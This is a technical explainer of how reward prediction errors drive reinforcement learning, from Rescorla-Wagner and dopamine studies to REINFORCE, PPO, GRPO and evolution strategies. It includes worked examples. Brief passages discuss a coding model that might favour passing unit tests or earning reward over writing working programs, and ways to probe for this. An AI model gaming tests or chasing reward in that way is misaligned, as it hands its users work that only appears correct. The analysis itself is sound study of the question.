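# How reward prediction errors change a model in reinforcement learning, and what preferences they leave behind

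## Reward, expectation and the difference between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called the reward. A training procedure then adjusts the program to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Engineers have used this method to build programs that play backgammon and chess, and it is now a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

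Many of these training procedures subtract an estimate of the expected reward from the actual reward, then use the difference, called the reward prediction error, to adjust the model. A reward of 1 therefore changes the model a lot if the estimate was 0.2 but hardly at all if it was 0.99. Psychologists came to this idea through experiments on animals, computer scientists turned it into algorithms in the 1980s, and neuroscientists reported a very similar signal in the brains of monkeys in the 1990s. Whether a system comes to want reward after many such adjustments is disputed.

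### The parts of a reinforcement learner

A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In current systems the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters, which changes the probabilities. OpenAI's tutorial *Intro to Policy Optimization* uses the example of a network whose last layer produces one unnormalised score, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Three actions with logits 2, 1 and 0 end up with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

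A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the starting situation to the end. Rewards may arrive at any step, and an action's return is the total reward that follows it. Designers often discount delayed rewards, multiplying them by a factor g between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With g = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later counts as 0.81. Wolfe points out in *Policy Gradients* that discounting is mathematically necessary for tasks that never end, because the sum of rewards might otherwise grow without limit.

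Language models fit this scheme easily. In *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026), the situation is the prompt together with everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Adding the token to the text produces the next situation, with no randomness. The response ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit, and a program called a verifier then assigns the reward. Where exact checking is possible, as in mathematics, *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the simplest version of that reward, which is 1 if the answer matches a reference answer and 0 if it does not. For code, unit tests can determine the reward instead. If the prompt asks for 7 times 8 and the model writes two lines of working followed by 56, the whole response receives a reward of 1. Tokens before the end receive no reward of their own, so without discounting,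 every token in the response has the same return.

*Soft-SVeRL* describes such checkers as reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the policy. That is fair for a comparison with a known number. A unit-test suite, however, checks only the cases its author included, so rewarding the policy for passing the tests is close to, but not the same as, rewarding it for writing a program that works.

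In this report, a preference is a stable tendency to choose one outcome over another, including in situations that were not part of training. A habit that appears only in one familiar setting would not count. Unlike the everyday word, this definition does not imply feelings.

### Learning from a wrong prediction

In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin found, in experiments on rats, that pairing a signal with an outcome is not enough to make an animal learn about the signal. For example, if a rat has learned that a light precedes food, it will learn almost nothing about a sound later added to the light, even though food follows the sound every time. The light already predicts the food, so the sound adds no new information. Psychologists call this blocking. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) treats it as the result that ruled out closeness in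 time alone as the cause of learning.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner gave the idea a formula in 1972. In its simplest form it reads:

new V = V + a(r − V)

V is the current estimate of the reward, r is the reward that arrives, and a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The bracketed term, r − V, is the prediction error. In *Models of Learning*, O'Reilly and den Ouden (2015) teach the rule with slot machines whose payout rates the player has to discover.

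Suppose a machine always pays 1, and a player starts with an estimate of V = 0 and a learning rate of 0.5. On the first pull, the error is 1 − 0 = 1, and the estimate rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second, the error is 0.5 and the estimate rises to 0.75. On the third, the error is 0.25 and the estimate rises to 0.875. Each pull halves the error, which falls below 0.001 by the eleventh. By then the payments barely change the estimate, because a reward that is almost fully expected leaves almost no error. If the machine instead failed to pay on the fourth pull, the error would be −0.875 and the estimate would drop to 0.4375, so a reward of zero can have a large effect when the estimate is high.

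The estimate also settles when payouts vary. If the machine pays 1 on seven pulls in ten, a small learning rate brings the estimate close to 0.7 and keeps it there. Wins then produce errors of about +0.3 and losses produce errors of about −0.7, but wins are more frequent, so the errors cancel on average. Each pull still moves the estimate slightly up or down, without lasting drift.

Blocking follows from the further assumption that the prediction is the sum of the values of all the signals present. If the light has a value of 1 and the new sound has a value of 0, the prediction is 1. The food is also worth 1, so the error is 0 and the sound gains no value.

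### Rewards that arrive late

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a whole trial as one event. It has no place for the order of things within the trial, and this becomes a serious gap when a choice and its result lie far apart. A rat in a maze may take a wrong turn and meet the dead end only many steps later. Temporal-difference learning, for which Sutton supplied the first formal results in 1988, closes the gap by letting each situation's estimate learn from the estimate that comes after it. V(now) now stands for all the discounted reward still to come from the present situation, and the error at each step is:

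error = r + gV(next) − V(now)

If the estimates are right, V(now) should on average equal the reward of this step plus the discounted value of the next situation. The prediction error is that sum minus V(now). When the estimate jumps from one moment to the next, the earlier estimate was too low, and the update raises it, even if no reward has arrived yet.

In a small example, a light comes on, a pause follows, and then a drop of juice worth 1 arrives. Here g = 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and both estimates start at 0.

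| Trial | Error at the step from light to pause | Error when the juice arrives | V(light) afterwards | V(pause) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |

On the first trial, only the pause gains value. On the second, the light begins to gain value too, and its error of 0.5 comes entirely from the new estimate for the pause. After many trials, both estimates approach 1 and the errors between light and juice disappear. The light still produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 if nothing announces it and the estimate before it stays near 0. If the juice then doesn't come, the error at the moment it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

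Neuroscientists had been recording nearly the same patterns from dopamine neurons, cells deep in the brain that release dopamine and that earlier work had tied to reward. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) connected these recordings to the theory. It reviewed experiments in which monkeys learned to touch a lever after a light came on and received fruit juice for doing so. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst at the juice. After several days of training, the burst came at the light, and the juice, now predicted, produced none. When a trained monkey made a mistake and no juice came, firing fell below its resting rate when the juice was due. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the recorded neurons showed these responses. A simulation built on the temporal-difference rule went through the same sequence, with the error starting at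 the reward and moving to the earliest signal.

Later work has both supported and complicated this reading. Dudhabhate and Costa report that the basic finding has held up across species and recording methods. They also report that artificially stimulating dopamine neurons in rats restored learning about a signal that blocking would otherwise have suppressed, which is evidence that the neurons cause learning rather than merely accompany it. But they also describe dopamine neurons with quite different activity, responses to a change in the kind of reward when its value stays the same, and dopamine-dependent learning that involves no reward. There is therefore a strong case that some dopamine activity behaves like a prediction error, but it has become hard to defend the claim that this is all dopamine does.

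The neurons responded similarly to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice, so the signal carried an amount but did not identify what had gone well. Schultz and colleagues warned that an animal with only this signal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. The problem extends well beyond monkeys, because a single number broadcast to a whole learner does not specify which of the many things present at the time it should strengthen.

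### Where the expectation sits

The monkey's brain both predicts reward and chooses actions, but in a machine prediction and action can be entirely separate. Saying what "the model expected" obscures this separation.

One common arrangement uses two networks. The policy produces the actions, and the critic estimates the return from each situation. According to OpenAI's tutorial, the training program usually fits the critic to the returns that the latest policy obtained, by reducing the squared difference between estimate and return, and repeats this as the policy changes. The critic's estimate then serves as the baseline, which the program subtracts from the return before it updates the policy. The prediction error therefore corrects the critic, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, and also determines whether the policy's actions become more or less probable, which that rule does not cover. The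 tutorial says that an agent that gets what it expected should "feel" neutral about it. OpenAI is right to put "feel" in quotation marks, because the neutrality consists of an update close to zero, and the expectation is an estimate from the critic.

A critic can also provide prediction errors partway through a response. In one variant described in *Trust the Critic More* (2026), the error for a token is the critic's estimate after the token minus its estimate before it. A reasoning step that raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.7 gets an error of +0.3 before the verifier scores the response.

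*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) notes that a critic for a large language model takes a lot of computation and memory. A popular method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use one. The training program instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Suppose it samples eight responses and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct response and 0 for the others. The average is 0.25, so each correct response gets an error of +0.75 and each incorrect one gets −0.25. GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns these into about +1.73 and −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same number. If all eight are correct, the average is 1 and every error is 0. The slot machine's reward also produces no error after many pulls, but in GRPO nothing has gradually learned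 to expect the reward. The program calculates the average from the current group and uses it for only one update.

In papers on language models, these differences are called advantages. Strictly, an action's advantage is how much better it is on average than the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation. The error from one rollout is a noisy estimate of that, so a lucky guess gets a positive error even if guessing is a poor way to answer.

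Neither arrangement requires the policy to contain an estimate of its own reward. In *Bellman Policy Optimization*, the policy's input is the prompt and the text so far. The reward and the baseline affect the policy only through changes to its parameters, made after the response is complete. A policy may still represent how well it is doing, since this information could well be useful for solving problems. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) presents a method that estimates value from the policy's own internal states, which could only work if those states contain some information about value. Finding out whether a given network has such a representation, and whether it affects what the network does, requires examining the network's internals, because the update rule doesn't determine either.

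### Three questions that need different evidence

Textbooks often state that the agent's objective is to maximise reward. This correctly describes the problem the designers set, but much confusion comes from reading it as a description of the trained network. Wolfe words it more carefully when he writes that "our goal" is to learn a policy that maximises total reward, which makes clear that the goal is the engineer's.

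In the equations for the methods above, training increases the expected reward over the prompts in the training set and the responses the policy produces. The policy-gradient formula gives the direction in which to move the parameters.

Someone has to run the trained system to find out what it does. Training may stall well short of the highest score. Two policies may also behave differently yet reach the same average score, so the average alone would not distinguish them.

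It is harder to establish what the trained system prefers, because different preferences tend to produce the same behaviour during training. A model that has learned to write programs and passes nearly all its unit tests might have a stable tendency towards programs that work, programs that pass tests, or whatever earns reward. As long as working programs pass the tests and passing the tests earns reward, all three tendencies produce the same code and training record. An experimenter can distinguish the first two with a faulty test that a correct program fails, and the last two by telling the model that today's grader ignores the tests and rewards short programs. One such choice would still be weak evidence, since the model may simply be following the wording of the instruction. Calling the tendency a preference would require seeing the same choice across many unfamiliar settings, and the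 model may instead have a collection of habits that don't favour any single outcome.

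## How a policy-gradient update works

A policy-gradient method uses the policy's attempts to estimate which small change to the parameters would raise the expected return fastest, and takes a step in that direction. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard derivation for a family of algorithms he named REINFORCE. The methods engineers now use on language models keep the core of his rule and differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward and how far they let one batch of rollouts move the policy.

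### From expected return to a rule for one rollout

The derivation is easiest with a single situation, a few possible actions and a reward that arrives at once. Let p(i) be the probability that the policy gives to action i, r(i) the average reward for that action, and J the expected reward. Then:

J = p(1)r(1) + p(2)r(2) + …

The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the list of rates at which it changes as each parameter changes. The rewards come from outside the network, so only the probabilities depend on the parameters:

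∇J = r(1)∇p(1) + r(2)∇p(2) + …

A learner cannot compute this sum from one attempt, because it needs the reward for every action and has tried only one. A rule from calculus solves the problem. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇log p(i) = ∇p(i)/p(i), and therefore ∇p(i) = p(i)∇log p(i). Substituting this gives:

∇J = p(1) × r(1)∇log p(1) + p(2) × r(2)∇log p(2) + …

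Each term now has a weight of p(i), which is how often the policy chooses that action. The sum is therefore an average over the policy's own choices:

∇J = average of [reward × ∇log p(chosen action)]

The training program can sample one action, observe its reward and multiply that reward by the gradient of the action's log-probability. The result is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected reward, meaning that it equals the true gradient on average, though a single estimate may be far off.

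Differentiating log p(i) introduces a division by p(i), which corrects for unequal sampling. An action with a probability of 0.01 comes up about once in a hundred attempts, and the division makes its update a hundred times larger when it does. The reward enters only as a number, so the update can be computed without knowing how a slightly different answer would have changed the score. This means a unit-test suite or a person's rating can supply the reward, even though neither has a gradient.

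The same steps work for a rollout with many actions. The probability of a whole rollout is the probability of its starting situation, multiplied at each step by the probability of the action and the probability of the situation that follows. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The starting situation and the environment's responses do not depend on the policy's parameters, so their gradients are zero. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, treats this as the crucial step for implementation, because only the token probabilities that the model itself computes are left:

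∇log P(rollout) = sum of ∇log p(action) over all the actions in the rollout

In the earlier example of 7 times 8, the correct response has a return of 1, so the update pushes up the log-probability of every token in it with a weight of 1, including any token that did nothing to help. Williams also derived this version, which he described as spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times. He found it especially slow in simulations.

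When rewards arrive at several points, the program can do better by weighting each action only by the rewards that come after it. According to OpenAI's tutorial, the earlier rewards contribute zero on average and only add noise. For a language model that receives a single reward at the end of its response, this is the same as weighting each action by the total reward.

Williams proved that the average update equals the step size times the gradient when every parameter has the same step size. If the step sizes differ but are all positive, the average update has a positive component along the gradient, so a small enough average step raises the expected reward. He did not prove that learning converges, or that it reaches the best policy if it does. He listed the lack of a general convergence theory and an apparent tendency to stop at false optima as two main disadvantages of the method.

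In policy-gradient methods, the parameters stay fixed during an attempt, and the variation comes from the choice of actions. Other methods perturb the parameters and compare the resulting models.

### Why a baseline leaves the average unchanged

The full REINFORCE rule subtracts a baseline b from the reward:

change in parameters = step size × (r − b) × ∇log p(chosen action)

The name is an acronym built from these factors. "Offset reinforcement" is r − b, which is the prediction error if b is the expected reward. "Characteristic eligibility" is Williams's term for the gradient of the log-probability.

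Subtracting b looks as though it should change what the policy learns, since a reward of 0.5 now pushes an action down whenever b is 0.75. The average update nevertheless stays the same. The part of it that comes from b is:

average of [b × ∇log p(chosen action)] = p(1) × b∇log p(1) + p(2) × b∇log p(2) + …

Each p(i)∇log p(i) is just ∇p(i), and b is the same in every term, so the sum becomes:

b × [∇p(1) + ∇p(2) + …] = b × ∇[p(1) + p(2) + …] = b × ∇1 = 0

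The action probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. A baseline shifts the reward for every action by the same amount, but a policy cannot make all its actions more probable at once. The baseline's effects on the update therefore cancel when weighted by how often each action occurs.

The proof works only if b is the same whichever action the policy samples, because otherwise b could not be moved outside the brackets. b can still vary between situations, so a hard prompt and an easy one can have different baselines. If b depends on the action, learning can stop completely. Suppose a predictor is given the chosen action and predicts its reward perfectly, giving 1.0 for the better of two actions and 0.5 for the worse. Using that prediction as the baseline would make every error zero, so the policy would never learn to favour the better action.

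The proof doesn't require b to be close to the expected reward, so the prediction error is a convenient choice among many that give the same average update. Williams said his analysis gave no basis for choosing among baselines. He recommended a running average of past rewards because it often sped up learning a great deal in simulations. After each reward, this average moves a fixed fraction of the way towards that reward, which is the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Williams also cited work by Peter Dayan showing that the baseline that makes the updates least noisy is not the average reward, although using it sped up learning only slightly in Dayan's simulations.

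### An example with two actions

Suppose a policy gives two actions a probability of 50% each. The better action always gets a reward of 1.0 and the worse one always gets 0.5. The parameters are the two logits, and the step size is 1. We track the gap, which is the better action's logit minus the worse action's.

For a softmax policy, the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability is 1 minus its probability with respect to its own logit, and the negative of the other action's probability with respect to the other logit. Here both actions have probability 0.5, so the gradients are +0.5 and −0.5. With no baseline, the update multiplies them by the reward. If the better action is sampled, its reward of 1.0 raises its logit by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5, so the gap grows by 1.0. If the worse action is sampled, its reward of 0.5 raises its logit by 0.25 and lowers the better action's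 by 0.25, so the gap shrinks by 0.5. The worse action becomes more probable in this case because its reward was positive.

Subtracting a baseline of 0.75, the expected reward, turns the rewards into errors of +0.25 and −0.25. Sampling the better action now widens the gap between the logits by 0.25. Sampling the worse action lowers its logit by 0.125 and raises the other by 0.125, which also widens the gap by 0.25.

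| Baseline | Change in gap if the better action is sampled | Change in gap if the worse action is sampled | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 10 | −9.0 | +9.5 | +0.25 |

Differentiating the expected reward gives the same average without sampling. The expected reward is p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 0.5, where p is the better action's probability. At p = 0.5, its gradient is p(1 − p) × 0.5 = +0.125 for the better action's logit and −0.125 for the other, so the gap between the two logits gets +0.25.

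The last row has an absurd baseline of 10, but its average is still correct. A poor baseline only makes the samples noisier. With a baseline of 0.75, a single sample gives the exact answer. With no baseline, it takes about nine samples for the typical error of their average to fall to 0.25, which is as large as the value being estimated. With a baseline of 10, it takes about 1,370.

The average updates are also equal only when they are computed from the same policy. After one sample without a baseline, the better action's probability is either 0.73 or 0.38, and the next sample comes from that changed policy. Learning can therefore proceed differently under two baselines even if their average updates from the same policy are equal.

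### One error for two learners

When situations differ, a critic can supply a better baseline than an average of past rewards. Researchers call this method actor-critic learning, where the policy is the actor. At each step, the training program computes one temporal-difference error, r + gV(next) − V(now), and uses it to update both the critic and the policy.

Suppose the critic's estimate for the present situation is 0.6. The policy takes an action, no reward arrives, and the critic's estimate for the next situation is 0.9. Without discounting, the error is 0 + 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3. The critic's update reduces this error. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.63, so the error would be 0.27 if the same thing happened again. The actor's update multiplies the error by the gradient of the action's log-probability. If the action was one of two equally likely ones and the step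 size is 1, its logit rises by 0.3 relative to the other action's, and its probability rises from 0.50 to about 0.57. If the next estimate had been 0.4, the error would have been −0.2, the critic's estimate would have fallen to 0.58, and the action would have become less probable.

As the action becomes habitual, the critic's estimate for the first situation approaches 0.9 and the error approaches zero. The actor then stops changing, but the habit that the error produced remains in its parameters.

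The actor's average update follows the gradient of expected return. The actor uses the prediction error to estimate that gradient with less noise, and does not maximise the error itself. If the critic is accurate for the current policy, positive and negative errors cancel on average, however good or bad the policy is, so the average error does not measure how well the policy performs.

A wrong critic can bias the average update through V(next), which stands in for future rewards and differs between actions that lead to different situations. If the next situation in the example were really worth 0.5, the correct error would have been −0.1, and the update would have strengthened an action that it should have weakened. V(now) cannot bias the average update, by the proof above, because it is a baseline that is the same for every action in the situation. Waiting for the actual return avoids the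 bias from V(next) but adds noise. Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), which Lambert calls the canonical method in modern systems with a critic, blends errors over one step, two steps and so on, with an adjustable number that sets how much weight the longer ones get.

Researchers long regarded a critic as nearly indispensable. Sutton (1999) observed that REINFORCE learns much more slowly than methods with learned value estimates and had received relatively little attention. He and his coauthors argued that reducing the noise with a value estimate appeared essential for rapid learning. The most popular methods for training language models on reasoning tasks have since returned to training without a critic.

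### Two readings of the critic's error

So far, "the error" has meant the target minus the estimate, computed before the critic's update. It can also mean the amount the update changes the estimate, divided by the learning rate. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, call the first the explicit error and the second the implicit error, and trace both readings to Sutton's 1988 paper. Their March preprint examines when the two agree.

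They always agree if the critic is a table with a separate entry for each situation. In the earlier juice example, the first trial raised the estimate for the pause from 0 to 0.5 at a learning rate of 0.5. Dividing the change by the learning rate gives 1, which equals the error at the juice.

The explicit and implicit errors can differ when an estimate is the sum of several adjustable parts, as in the Rescorla-Wagner account of blocking. Suppose a light and a sound, both new and both worth 0, appear together before food worth 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The explicit error is 1. Each signal gains 0.1, so the combined prediction rises by 0.2, and dividing that by the learning rate gives an implicit error of 2. Rojas and Lee show that for linear critics like this one, the implicit error is the explicit error multiplied by the squared length of the vector that describes the situation. Here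 the vector is (1, 1), and its squared length is 2.

Updating on a batch of situations is another reason the two errors differ, because adjusting the estimate for one situation also changes the estimates for others that share its parameters. In a deep network, which has many layers of nonlinear functions, no simple formula relates the two errors.

To measure the gap, Rojas and Lee trained Q-learning algorithms, which estimate the value of each action, on two tasks with four runs per condition. In the pendulum-balancing task, the errors differed even with a linear critic, and the gap was larger with a network that had two hidden layers. In the Atari game Breakout, the gap was larger with a network of 6.7 million parameters than with one of 0.4 million. In both tasks it shrank as learning settled. Rojas and Lee attribute the larger gaps to nonlinearity, but their experiments do not isolate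 its effect. The pendulum comparison added batch updates along with the hidden layers, and the two Breakout networks had the same number and types of layers and differed in width.

The distinction matters in practice when an algorithm reuses the error for another purpose. Some methods keep a running estimate of the average reward per step and correct it with the temporal-difference error. In Breakout, the explicit error could make this estimate diverge, whereas the implicit error kept it much more stable. Rojas and Lee also used the implicit error to train the actor in A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on a simulated running robot. It performed slightly better than the usual explicit error over eight runs, after a search through 20 combinations of step sizes for each version. A slight advantage on one task is a weak reason to change the standard method, and explicit errors already work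 well in actor-critic training.

In a deep network, the size of the computed error does not determine how far the critic's expectation moves, so "received minus expected" is less definite than it sounds. Methods that use a group average as the baseline are unaffected, because that baseline has no parameters to update.

### Reusing rollouts with PPO

The derivation assumes that the rollouts come from the current policy. Each update changes the policy, so the old rollouts no longer represent it. Generating new ones for every small step takes a lot of compute, especially when a response runs to thousands of tokens, so engineers want to take several steps on each batch.

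Programmers implement the policy gradient by defining a "loss", a quantity whose downhill direction at the current parameters matches the uphill direction of expected return. OpenAI's tutorial warns that this match holds for only one step. If the program keeps reducing the loss on the same batch, the policy's real performance usually collapses.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) makes limited reuse possible. For each sampled action, the program computes the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that collected the data. Multiplying by this ratio corrects for the fact that the action would now come up more or less often. PPO also clips the ratio, meaning that it replaces values outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. Its objective for each action is:

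the smaller of (ratio × advantage) and (clipped ratio × advantage)

If a token had a probability of 0.30 when the policy produced it and ε is 0.2, the clipping range for its probability is 0.24 to 0.36. The effect of clipping depends on the sign of the advantage estimate and on where earlier steps have moved the token's probability.

| Advantage estimate | Current probability | Further push on this token |
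|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.38 | None |
| Positive | 0.20 | Up |
| Negative | 0.20 | None |
| Negative | 0.38 | Down |

PPO stops pushing the probability only once it has moved far enough in the desired direction. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the objective still pushes it back. Between 0.24 and 0.36, PPO behaves like an ordinary policy gradient.

Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond the clipping range, but the probability can still end up there. A token at 0.35 may jump past 0.36 in one large step, and updates for other tokens can carry it further because they change the same parameters. The range is also proportional to the starting probability, so the push stops at 0.72 for a token that starts at 0.60 and at 0.012 for one that starts at 0.01. Lambert notes that this may hold back learning about rare but important tokens, such as a key step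 in an argument.

On the first step after a batch is collected, every ratio is exactly 1, so nothing is clipped and the gradient equals that of the ordinary rule with the same advantages. Lambert says one to four steps per batch are common. Manning's *Reinforcement Learning*, a publisher's summary of Lambert's chapter, adds that clipping often has no effect for language models trained with one step per batch.

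In the usual version for language models, PPO computes advantages using a critic, a copy of a large language model that estimates a value at every token. Training from human feedback also uses a reward model, which predicts which answers people would prefer, and a frozen copy of the original policy. The reward in the prediction error is often the reward model's score minus a penalty applied when the policy's token probabilities drift from those of the frozen copy. The critic learns to predict this penalized reward.

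### The group average in GRPO

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the critic with the group's average reward. In the earlier group of eight answers with two correct, the error was +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each incorrect one, before division by the standard deviation.

The group average does not quite meet the condition of the baseline proof, because each response contributes to its own baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each response only with the others. For a correct answer in the same group, one of the other seven is correct, so the error is 1 − 1/7, or about +0.86. For a wrong answer, two of the other seven are correct, so the error is 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. These are the GRPO errors before division, multiplied by 8/7. Lambert shows that the two methods' errors differ in this way for any group, by a factor that depends only on the group's size.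 Including a response in its own baseline therefore makes the average update slightly smaller but does not change its direction.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because the divisor varies from prompt to prompt.

| Correct answers out of eight | Errors before division (correct, wrong) | Errors after division (correct, wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875, −0.125 | +2.65, −0.38 |
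| 2 | +0.75, −0.25 | +1.73, −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.5, −0.5 | +1, −1 |
| 7 | +0.125, −0.875 | +0.38, −2.65 |

The division enlarges every error in the table, especially those for very hard and very easy prompts. Liu and colleagues regard this as a bias and leave the division out in their 2025 proposal, which Lambert discusses under the name Dr. GRPO. But Lambert notes that when only one answer in eight is correct, that answer may be the most valuable in the batch, and removing the division reduces its weight.

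If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward prediction error is zero. A prompt therefore contributes to learning only while the policy gets some answers right and others wrong.

Standard GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses. In an example from Lambert, two responses have the same advantage, but one is four tokens long and the other is seven. Each token in the shorter response receives a gradient of 0.25, and each token in the longer one receives 0.14. When both answers are wrong, each token in the longer one is therefore pushed down less. Dr. GRPO instead divides by a fixed maximum length, and another variant, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the batch. Both give every token the same weight. Because standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation and the response length, its average update is not exactly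 the gradient of expected reward, even when the rollouts are fresh.

### Methods in use on language models in 2025 and 2026

The choice of method depends partly on where the reward comes from. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, reports that engineers usually use PPO for training on human feedback and GRPO for training on verifiable rewards, though either method could be used for both. Lambert traces the use of PPO for human feedback to ChatGPT, which was widely understood to use a variant of PPO, and the use of GRPO for verifiable rewards to the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in its DeepSeekMath paper and used it again for its V3 and R1 models. GRPO became popular for reasoning tasks after R1's release.

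PPO's ratio for a single token can vary widely in long responses and in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. Two further variants address this. Suppose a successful response has three tokens with ratios of 1.5, 0.9 and 1.0, and the upper limit is 1.2. PPO and GRPO would not push the first token any further. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. Here it is about 1.11, which is within the limit, so all three tokens keep their push. Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO) keeps a separate ratio for each token but uses it only as a weight. It caps the first token's weight at 1.2 and still applies the push.

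| Method | Source of the baseline | Ratio | Effect of going past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Any value independent of the action | None | No limit |
| RLOO | Average of the other responses | None | No limit |
| PPO | Critic | Per token | The token's push stops |
| GRPO | Group average | Per token | The token's push stops |
| GSPO | Group average | Per response | The whole response's push stops |
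| CISPO | Group average | Per token | The weight stays at the limit and the push continues |

Lambert says that GSPO and CISPO came from organisations that train large mixture-of-experts models, and that academics have studied them less in experiments on smaller models. His account covers published methods, so companies with secret training recipes may well use something else.

He also describes two changes in practice. Many projects that train on verifiable rewards have switched off the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the checker's score is the main influence on the update. Many also now generate responses on one set of processors while updating the policy on another, so the responses often come from a slightly outdated policy. Even with identical parameters, the two systems may compute slightly different token probabilities. Engineers correct for this with another ratio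 and cap it, which makes training steadier but introduces a small bias.

The critic has become less central but is still being developed. According to Manning's summary, GRPO and RLOO are reducing the role of GAE in modern language models. Yet two of the 2026 papers described earlier, *Trust the Critic More* and *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, develop new ways of estimating value within a response. Unlike a group average, a good critic can distinguish the step that fixed a failing solution from the steps around it.

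## Hill climbing over whole models

A policy-gradient method runs the current model, compares the reward with a baseline, and then changes the parameters. Hill climbing changes the parameters first, then runs the changed model and checks whether it receives more reward than the old one. Both methods use the difference between received and expected reward, but hill climbing uses it to evaluate a change to the whole model and doesn't attribute it to particular actions.

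### Keep or discard

The simplest version of hill climbing is greedy. A program adds small random numbers to the model's parameters, runs the new model several times and averages the returns. If the average is higher than the old model's, the program keeps the new parameters. Otherwise it restores the old ones. Then it tries another change. *Policy Search* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides, lists variants that test several changes and take the best, or pick at random among the good ones.

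Hill climbing needs only a score, so it works even when the policy has no gradient. But Parr warns that such searches can be particularly inefficient when scores are noisy or the model has many parameters. In the earlier two-action example, a policy that chose equally between rewards of 1.0 and 0.5 earned 0.75 on average. If a random change raises the better action's logit by 0.3 relative to the other's, its probability rises to 0.57 and the expected reward to 0.787, a gain of 0.037. A single reward typically differs from the average by 0.25, so the program must run each model about 90 times before the typical error in the comparison is as small as the gain. The policy gradient with a baseline of 0.75 found the right direction from one sample because it uses calculus to find how each parameter affects the chosen action's probability, while hill climbing has to measure that effect from the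 scores.

### How selection favours luck

Choosing the best of many noisy results also introduces a bias. Suppose a program tests 100 changes that do nothing, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking change will seem about 2.5 better than the old model. If the program tests that change again, the average measured gain will be 0.

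Mixing in some useful changes only partly solves this. If the true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the winner looks about 2.8 better on average, but its true gain averages only about 0.56. A lucky score can also block later improvements if the program records it as the score to beat. A change with a true gain of 1 would beat a recorded gain of 2.5 only about one time in 15.

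Testing each useless change 100 times and averaging the results cuts the winner's false advantage from 2.5 to 0.25. Lehman, Chen and colleagues took a similar precaution in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017). They used a genetic algorithm, which mutates a population of networks and keeps the best. Each network's score came from only five runs, so they ran the top 20 another 100 times each before choosing one to study.

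Luck affects policy gradients too, but a useless action's lucky and unlucky rewards push its probability in opposite directions and cancel on average. A program that keeps only the highest-scoring model discards the unlucky results, so they can't cancel the lucky ones.

### Averaging many changes

Evolution strategies use every result, including the bad ones. The program makes many copies of the model, perturbs each copy's parameters with its own random numbers, and scores them all. It then updates the original:

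new parameters = old parameters + step size × average of [normalised reward × perturbation]

The program normalises the rewards by subtracting the population's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, four copies of a one-parameter model might be perturbed by +1, +0.5, −0.5 and −1, and earn rewards of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.6, so the errors are +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. Multiplying each error by its perturbation gives 0.2, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.2, which average 0.125. Dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.16 raises this to about 0.79, so the parameter moves up by 0.79 times the step size. The two low-reward copies contribute as much as the two high-reward ones, because a low reward in one direction is evidence for moving the parameter in the other.

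The population average is a baseline, much like the group average in GRPO. Lehman and colleagues note that one can view an evolution strategy as a policy gradient in which the "action" is choosing a whole set of parameters.

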